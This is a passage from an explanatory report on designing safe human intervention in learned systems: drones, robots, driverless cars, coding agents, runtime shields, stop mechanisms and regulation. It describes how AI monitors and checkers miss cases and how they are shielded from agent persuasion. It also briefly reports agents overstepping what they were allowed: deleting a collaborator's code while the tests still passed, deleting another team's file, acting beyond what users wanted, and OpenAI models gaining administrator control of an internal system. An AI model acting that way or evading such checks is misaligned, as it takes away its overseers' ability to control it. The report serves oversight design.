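- The gated design uses the override data to strengthen, weaken or shift each feature of the flight data before it enters the memory.

The policies also had to be trained with overrides. The share of training flights with an override rose gradually from zero to half. Each override began at a random moment and lasted 5 to 20 steps.

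Ordinary training would draw the wrong lesson from these steps. Suppose the policy proposes a left turn into another aircraft, and the supervisor turns right and avoids it. The good result would make the policy more likely to propose the left turn next time. The researchers therefore masked the update to the policy:

advantage used in training = A if the policy was in control, and 0 if a supervisor was

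Here A measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. The critic still learned from the overridden steps, and the memory kept updating during them, so the policy could learn how to resume control.

The mask does not make the agent safely interruptible, because what happens during an override can still affect the credit given to the actions just before it. This mattered little here because overrides during training came at random times, regardless of what the drone did.

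All three designs did better than the standard policy when overrides came at scheduled times, and they flew about as well or better without overrides. The table also includes two tests with less regular overrides.

| Test | Standard policy | Policies told about overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides: collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled overrides: missions lost | 23% | 7–14% |
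| Overrides more likely as aircraft get closer: missions lost | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator: missions lost | 65% | 21–25% |

The standard policy trained with the same random overrides and the same mask, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

The designs were less consistent when the supervisor always took over if another aircraft came within 2 metres. The dual-feature design lost about 24% of missions and the gated design 29%. The dual-memory design lost about 47%, little better than the standard policy. Conrad and colleagues suggest that this design uses the override data too late, after the flight data has already changed the memory.

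In the human test, one operator watched the drone on a map and took over once per flight, to prevent a collision or redirect the drone towards its destination. Each design had 40 flights. The gap between 65% and 25% is unlikely to be chance, but another operator might take over at different moments and steer differently.

The two-dimensional simulation is much simpler than real airspace. Identical training can also produce different policies, so some of the differences among the three designs may be due to chance, and the researchers call for tests with more training seeds.

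The results also exclude every pair in which either drone collided during the override or within 15 steps of handback. This avoids blaming the policy when a supervisor returns control just before an unavoidable crash. But handing back control at such a moment is itself dangerous, and the published collision rates do not reflect that risk.

### Robots and cars

There is less direct evidence from other machines. Robot-arm researchers have mostly dealt with position, making sure the policy resumes from a situation it can handle. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator keeps control until the robot is back in a recoverable state. *RaC* (2025) helps operators find such a state by colouring the camera image to show where the robot's grippers spent their time in earlier demonstrations. If the robot fails to scoop up a burger, for example, the operator moves it back to a familiar position and lets it try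 again.

A person may misjudge which situations the policy can recover from. *RoboRecover* (2026) found that one robot policy can recover from situations that are difficult for another. It uses this finding to build an automatic helper that takes over for 30 steps and then returns control to the original policy.

Software can also check whether the robot is ready to resume control. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses separate tests for takeover and handback. Both compare the robot's camera view and the policy's proposed movements with records of successful attempts. The takeover test uses records from the current phase of the task, while the handback test uses records from the whole task. The wider comparison makes sense at handback because the operator may have moved the robot to a later or earlier phase.

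*Body and Soul* (2026) adds a check after handback. A vision-language model supervises the robot's policy and takes over when it fails. In one test, the policy kept delivering a knife when the task called for a peeler. The supervisor moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the policy finished the task. Before each handback, the supervisor makes sure the target is visible and within reach, and repeats the instruction for the current stage. After handback, it lets the policy act briefly and checks for progress.

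None of these methods isolates the effect of an override on a robot's memory. The closest evidence comes from *BPP* (2026), which studies robot policies that use past observations. Such policies can learn accidental patterns in their training histories and fail when a new history looks different. Policies that predicted 50 actions at a time relied less on these patterns than policies that predicted ten. An override also produces an unfamiliar history, but *BPP* did not test overrides.

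Records of human takeovers could provide more evidence if they separated the robot's own actions, the intervention and the period after control returns, as *Physical AI* recommends. The paper counts a task as assisted if a person stepped in at any point, even if the robot then finished it alone. Without these distinctions, nobody can tell from a log how often a policy fails after handback.

The large body of research on takeovers in cars contains little about returning control to the car. The review by Liang and colleagues, for example, does not cover how the car drives after the driver hands back control.

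### Coding agents whose work changes midway

A person who edits a coding agent's files partway through a task changes the agent's situation, much as a pilot changes the drone's position. The agent's memory is the text of its session, which may still contain the old version of a file. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowered the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answered that the order did not qualify.

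Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *SWE-Shift*, with a method much like the matched drone flights. They paused a coding agent partway through a task and saved its state, then resumed it twice, once with no change and once with a change that affected the task. The changes included edits by other people, new requirements and expired tool sessions. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62% to 18%.

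Stale memory does not explain the whole drop, because the task was often harder after a change. The agent had to pass additional checks, such as preserving other people's work and obtaining up-to-date evidence. In one case, a collaborator added a new function while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the function at first but later deleted it, and all 39 original tests still passed.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of interrupting an agent from the effect of what the edit contained. A simulated user changed the code while an agent was working on it. Edits that conflicted with the task reduced the success rate of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Small edits that did not conflict with it reduced the average for seven of those models by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did almost no harm. In 63% of the failures the researchers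 examined, the agent had left the conflicting code in place.

The conflicting edits were deliberately wrong, so the experiment shows how agents cope with a mistaken user rather than a typical one. The strongest models coped well. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT 5.5 lost 1.3, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5.

Telling the drone's policy about an override helped a great deal, but telling coding agents about an edit did not consistently help. In tests on four models, adding a user message to an edit improved one model's results and worsened the other three's, compared with making the same edit silently. The drone's policy had trained with its override flag, so it could learn what to do when the flag appeared. A message can also persuade an agent to accept a bad edit.

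Erasing old memory has also helped agents. Huang and colleagues gave five systems a notice of the change, then an up-to-date view of the files, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the share of runs that succeeded both with and without the change by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems. A coding agent loses little by forgetting an old version of a file because it can usually read the file again, but the drone cannot look again at an aircraft that has flown out of range.

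## Which design choices make intervention safe?

A drone keeps flying whether or not anyone is in control, so engineers have to decide in advance what a system does while it waits for a person's decision and what it does if none comes.

### Somewhere safe to wait

A fallback state is one in which a system can safely wait for help. A driverless taxi parked at the kerb is in a fallback state because nothing gets worse while a remote worker looks through its cameras. The taxi is in danger if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing.

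An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The drone in Conrad and colleagues' simulation flies at constant speed, so the closest it could come to waiting is to circle in a clear area. A drone that can hover still has a limited battery. If the battery lasts six more minutes and landing takes two, the pilot has four minutes to solve the problem. A state works as a fallback only if

t_safe > t_help

where t_safe is how long the state stays safe and t_help is how long it takes somebody to deal with the problem. A drone that can't count on help within four minutes needs a further fallback, such as landing at a site its operator chose before take-off.

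Stopping can also do damage in software. If an agent moves $100 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other, stopping between the two steps leaves the money missing from both. Databases solve this with transactions, which apply either all of a group of changes or none, so an interrupted transfer leaves the original balances in place. An agent that moves records between two companies' databases may have no transaction that covers both. Its designers then have to mark the points where the job can safely pause, and delay any request to stop until the next one.

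Moving to a fallback state can itself be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the safe choice was to stay still.

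A car may also have several places to stop, some much better than others. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane, lists the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible stopping areas. A car on the hard shoulder can usually wait much longer than one in a live lane.

### Acting while the fallback is within reach

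A fallback state helps only if the system can still get there. Runtime assurance can enforce this with one rule: allow an action only if every state that could follow is one from which the system can still reach a fallback state. In symbols, the monitor allows action a in state s only if

Next(s, a) ⊆ R

The monitor allows action a in state s only if every state in Next(s, a), the set of all states that could follow, is also in R, the set of states from which the fallback remains reachable. Otherwise, the monitor carries out a fallback action. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a monitor a shield. Some shields check the action the policy has chosen, while others give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

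Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, with a standstill as its fallback state. If the car travels at speed v, brakes at rate b and takes time t to start braking, it needs a distance of

v × t + v² / 2b

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 metres to stop, and each second of reaction time before braking adds another 20 metres.

| Who brakes | Reaction time | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
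|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.5 s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Person | 5 s | 100 m | 40 m | 140 m |

If the sensors detect the obstacle 180 metres away and the car alerts the driver at once, a driver who needs five seconds to respond will start braking 80 metres before the obstacle. If they detect it at 100 metres, the same driver will start braking just as the car reaches it. The monitor can deal with both cases.

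These distances suggest that the monitor should handle anything that might require braking within the next few seconds, and the driver should handle questions that can wait, such as whether to take another route. When there is time for both to act, the car should alert the driver at least 150 metres out. If the warning came at 140 metres, the driver would start braking at 40 metres, but the monitor has to decide at 50 metres whether to intervene, before it can detect the driver's response.

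A shield makes this decision repeatedly, say every half second. At 52 metres from the obstacle, the policy proposes to accelerate from 20 to 21 metres per second. Half a second later the car would be 41.75 metres away and would need 44.1 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the action. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 42 metres away and need 40 to stop, so the shield allows it. At the next check, holding the same speed would leave 32 metres, less than the 40 it needs to stop, so the shield brakes.

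### What a shield requires and what it costs

The shield's guarantee works by induction. The system starts in R. Every action the shield allows keeps it in R, and so does every fallback action, so it never loses its way out. For this argument to hold, engineers have to prove that:

- Next(s, a) includes everything that could happen before the following check, including sensor errors and other people's movements.
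- From every state in R, the fallback controller reaches the fallback state without passing through an unsafe one.
- The shield finishes its calculation, and the switch works, before time runs out.

The policy isn't on this list. The guarantee would hold for an untrained network, or for one that keeps learning in flight.

If the shield also filters the pilot's commands, the proof requires no assumption about how the pilot flies. But the pilot then can't overrule the shield when its sensors are wrong, which may be exactly when a person is needed.

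A shield is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. For example, a monitor that assumes a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² will intervene 50 metres from an obstacle, and the car will start braking at 40 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The monitor would have had to intervene at 90 metres to avoid the collision.

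Cautious assumptions cost performance. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. To be able to stop in time with the same brakes and reaction time, the car has to satisfy

0.5v + v² / 10 ≤ 15

which limits it to 10 metres per second, half its previous speed. If the shield allowed for pedestrians behind every parked vehicle on a street, the car would have to drive slowly all the way along it. If it also allowed for a pedestrian who might run out one metre ahead, the car could barely move. Designers have to decide which events the guarantee will cover.

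A policy trained behind a shield may also come to rely on it. If the shield always brakes in time, training does little to teach the policy to brake early, and it may perform badly if somebody later removes the shield.

The evidence on shields for learned policies is still limited. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in problems with a small number of discrete states and actions. Larger problems often require a learned safety certificate, which, in their view, must itself be proven correct.

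Runtime assurance has a longer record with human pilots. Many F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. This is evidence for the method, but the ground is an unusually easy hazard to predict because it doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

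### Undo, staging and permissions

A supervisor who can undo an action doesn't have to catch every mistake beforehand. Luo and colleagues point out that a saved snapshot can often restore a digital agent's earlier state, whereas restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has damaged. A robot can try again after folding a towel badly but not after breaking an egg.

Some digital actions are permanent. An agent can't recall a password it has posted in public, and other people may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. If an agent changes the price of a $1,000 laptop to $10 and 300 customers place orders, the shop still has to deal with those orders after restoring the price.

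Designers can make many actions reversible by delaying their permanent effect. A delete command can move a file to a holding area for 30 days, and an email can wait ten minutes in an outbox. When the agent in Gray Swan's tests deleted another team's file, a holding area would have let that team recover it.

Staging means trying out a change where it can do little harm. The agent works on a copy of the database, and a person or a test program checks the result before it replaces the original. A company can also release the change to 1% of its customers first, so that an error that shows up at this stage affects only those customers.

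Permissions limit the damage even when nobody notices a mistake. An agent with read-only access to a database can misreport its contents but can't erase them. A $50 spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase at $50, provided the agent can't repeat it.

These ideas appear together in a coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of permission:

- Claude Code can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing.
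- It can edit files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits and restore earlier versions.
- A separate model has to approve nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The amount of checking depends on how much harm an action could do and how easily the user could reverse it. The agent's routine work goes ahead without delay. When a user switches on this mode, the software also cancels any standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since these would bypass the checks where they matter most.

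The third tier catches most dangerous actions but not all. In Anthropic's tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checker also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers it a clear improvement over having no checks.

### What to ask the person

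In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

A request for human approval can be just as vague. If an agent asks "May I fix the database?", the person has little to judge. The person can judge better if the agent states the action, its size and whether it is reversible, as in "May I delete 4,312 customer records that have had no orders since 2019? I can restore them for 30 days." A monitor can then also check that the agent does what the person approved and no more.

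When an agent asks about every command, people soon approve its requests with little thought, as the experiment with planted commands showed. Approving a whole plan gives a person fewer and more meaningful decisions. But the agent may depart from its plan, so an approval should set limits that a separate program enforces. For example, if a person approved a plan to change three files and run the tests, the agent could do so without asking again, but would need approval before changing a fourth file.

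The person also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose the drone's software overlooks 1% of nearby aircraft, and a pilot with a separate radar display overlooks 20%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.2%. If the pilot's screen instead shows only the aircraft that the software has detected, both will miss the full 1%, and the pilot's approval offers no protection against these errors.

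For a software agent, independent information could be a list of changed files produced by the operating system, or test results from a machine the agent can't alter. Anthropic applies the same principle to its automatic checker, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave the checker the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

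The checker doesn't see the tools' output, so if an agent asks to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the output might contain hostile instructions.

Designers also have to choose what happens if the person doesn't reply. For most irreversible actions, the agent should wait. A drone on a collision course can't wait, so it should ask early and let its monitor act when the time budget runs out.

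### Stops that don't depend on the agent

An instruction such as "stop when the user tells you to" works only if the agent obeys it. A stop mechanism is more dependable if it works outside the policy and uses controls that the agent can't change. For example, the operating system can end a program regardless of what the program is calculating, and a relay can cut power to a motor regardless of what command the policy sends.

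The stop button has to be separate from any system the agent could take control of. In 2026, OpenAI models gained administrator control of an internal system, which showed that an agent may acquire permissions its developers never meant to give it. If the stop button had been a program on that system, the models might have been able to disable it. Stopping an agent also has to stop everything it has started, including copies of itself, scheduled jobs and other agents.

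Training an agent to be indifferent to interruptions, as in safe interruptibility, removes a reason to resist them. An external stop complements this training by also removing the agent's means of resisting.

Cutting the power isn't always the safest way to stop a machine. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, therefore defines three kinds of stop. One removes power immediately, another brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, and the third brings it to a halt but leaves the power on.

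Supervisors of learned agents can have a similar range of responses, from mild to severe.

| Response | Software agent | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Run fewer commands per minute | Make only gentle turns |
| Pause | Finish the current transaction, then wait | Fly a holding pattern |
| Isolate | Lose its passwords and network access | Fly on a simple autopilot, with the policy disconnected |
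| Shut down | End the program and everything it started | Land, then cut the motors |

People can act on weak evidence when mild options are available. If a pilot can only do nothing or crash-land the drone, the pilot will wait until danger is almost certain. A holding pattern delays the flight by a minute or two, so the pilot can order one even if the alarm may be false.

A program can also escalate its response automatically. When Claude Code's checker refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

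The agent's software should also switch to the fallback state when the supervisor's equipment or link fails, so that the policy doesn't keep running unsupervised. For example, the remote station can send the drone a short signal every tenth of a second, and the drone can enter its holding pattern if it receives nothing for one second.

### Testing the interruptions

A test without an override provides little evidence of what happens after one. Engineers should therefore interrupt the agent at many moments and compare each run with an uninterrupted one, as Conrad and colleagues did.

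Engineers usually can't test every possible override. A one-minute flight with ten decisions a second has 600 steps, so a single override lasting 5 to 20 steps could occur in 9,416 ways, not counting the different actions the supervisor could take during it. Engineers can instead test a random sample of overrides and apply the same statistics as for the policy alone.

Supervisors rarely step in at random, so testing overrides at random moments isn't enough. The standard drone policy lost about twice as many missions when overrides became more likely near other aircraft. Tests should concentrate on close encounters and periods when progress has stalled. They should also include supervisors who respond late, make the wrong correction or hand back control just before a collision. A test that excludes crashes that happen immediately after handback would miss this last mistake.

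Engineers can test a software agent by stopping it after each step of a job. If a database change has 12 steps, they run it 12 times, stop it after a different step each time, and check whether they can either finish the job or restore the original data. They can also cut the network connection halfway through a step, since real failures don't only happen between steps.

The fallback needs its own tests. Engineers can check that a drone finds its landing site with a weak battery, or that a backup restores the whole database. A company that makes backups every night but has never restored one doesn't know whether it can recover its data. The tests need repeating after any change to the policy, the monitor or the supervisor's screen, because each affects how the others behave.

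### Cooling a data centre

Google has used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to control cooling in its data centres. In 2016 the system only recommended settings, and human operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was applying its own settings.

Every five minutes, the data centre's AI system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use. It rejects settings that break its safety limits or whose effects it can't predict with enough certainty, then picks the most efficient of the rest. The local control system checks that choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controller then takes over smoothly.

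This controller is a good fallback because it has run data centres for years. The five-minute interval also gives the local system and the operators time to act.

DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over the first months. The engineers had restricted the system to narrower limits than the equipment could handle and acknowledged that this gave up some savings. In later experiments at two commercial sites, a reinforcement learning system saved about 9% and 13%. These figures show that a system can save substantial energy within safety limits, but they don't measure how well the safeguards would handle a rare fault.

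### Flying a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, policies trained by reinforcement learning flew it on 21 test flights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These flights included the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot in another F-16.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch off the AI. If the experimental software exceeds set limits, the aircraft automatically disconnects it and returns control to the safety pilot through the standard F-16 controls. The test teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to more aggressive ones, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in the process.

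According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if none had needed a pilot to step in, the true rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

The dogfights also show why a safety pilot can't be the only protection. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were flying straight towards each other, they were little more than a second from colliding. Few people could notice an error, decide what to do and take over in that time. Rules and automatic limits that apply earlier have to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart, while the pilot deals with slower problems and recovers the aircraft after the software disconnects.

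### Helping driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, can request help from a remote worker when they encounter something confusing, such as an unclear lane closure. The worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software continues to drive and can reject a suggestion that it assesses as unsafe.

Under this arrangement, a slow reply usually delays the car without making it less safe, because the car handles braking and steering itself. One worker can also support many cars. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That ratio is far higher than the eight to 12 drones or robots one person could supervise in earlier studies, because most cars need no help at any given moment.

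This ratio causes trouble when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. The company reported that the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. It later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

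The passengers in the waiting cars were probably safe. But a line of stopped cars can block an ambulance, so a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a hundred. It would help if cars made fewer unnecessary requests and had a fallback that moved them out of the road before they waited.

### What regulators require

Official rules and advice already contain many of these design choices, though with different scope and force.

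| Rule or advice | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 8 | AI agents | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Cars that keep their lane on motorways | In force |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Driverless and partly driverless vehicles | Adopted in June; the version for vehicle approvals still awaits its final step |

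The 2026 Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting of AI researchers, companies and government institutes. Of the safeguards for software agents in these texts, its eighth principle, interruptibility, comes closest to a full list. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. The Consensus advises developers to place these controls outside the agent's reasoning and to provide responses ranging from slowing the agent to shutting it down. Whoever controls the system in which the agent runs should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

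Making intervention safe "at any point" is hard because every stage of the task needs a fallback, and some actions can't be undone. This principle is most useful if designers apply it before they give an agent a task, by removing or delaying irreversible steps.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A person must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Supervisors must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The article sets no time limit for a takeover. Cars and civil drones mostly fall under separate EU safety laws, so the article affects them only indirectly.

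These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. For systems built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry.

UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific because it covers a single task. The driver can override the system at any time. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and switches off any films or games on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can bring it to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. This is slightly longer than the average time budget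 of nearly nine seconds that Liang and colleagues derived from driving experiments.

The regulation also has an emergency rule similar to the braking example. A collision risk counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent the crash. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, this happens 40 metres from the obstacle. The car must then act by itself, whether or not it has asked the driver for help.

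The newer UN rules extend to vehicles with no driver. They require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from those that don't. Systems that do must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a fallback state.

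According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and its monitoring of vehicles in service. This approach suits learned policies because a fixed set of tests could easily miss their weaknesses. But it depends on how well regulators can judge a manufacturer's argument.

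The rules exist as a technical standard that countries write into their own laws and as draft regulation 185, which would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Some details that matter for intervention were still unsettled shortly before the vote. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from an engineering standards body, noted in April that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its fallback state but stopped in an unsafe place. A fleet could therefore have a good record of completed stops even if some blocked a railway crossing. The same month, WMG (2026), a research group at the University of Warwick, asked the UN to define remote monitoring,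 remote assistance and remote intervention, and to state which of them the regulation covers. The three differ greatly in how quickly a person must respond.

The US federal road-safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It will accept comments until at least July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*.

### When the safeguard fails

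Each of these safeguards can itself go wrong. A monitor can brake for a shadow and cause a rear-end collision, and an undo command can restore the wrong version of a file. Two safeguards can also interfere with each other, which is why Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe car.

A simple calculation shows when a monitor is worth having. Let p be the chance that the policy causes an accident on a flight without the monitor, m the share of those accidents that the monitor fails to prevent, and q the chance that the monitor itself causes one. The total risk with the monitor is roughly

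p × m + q

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, m is 1% and q is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a ninth of the original risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the monitor, so a better policy would hardly reduce it. If the monitor caused an accident once in 500 flights, the drone would be safer without it.

A monitor can be small enough to check thoroughly. For example, a braking rule might have two inputs, distance and speed, and one line of arithmetic. Engineers can work out what it does for every combination of inputs, which nobody can do for a large policy network. They can also give the monitor separate sensors, so that one dirty camera doesn't feed bad data to both the policy and its monitor.

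This reply holds only if somebody checks the small part together with its sensors and the people who have to respond to it. Boeing's 737 MAX had a fairly simple program that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots couldn't recover, and the crashes killed 346 people.

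The program was simple enough for Boeing to correct. The revised version compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the aircraft climbs too steeply, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it back up.
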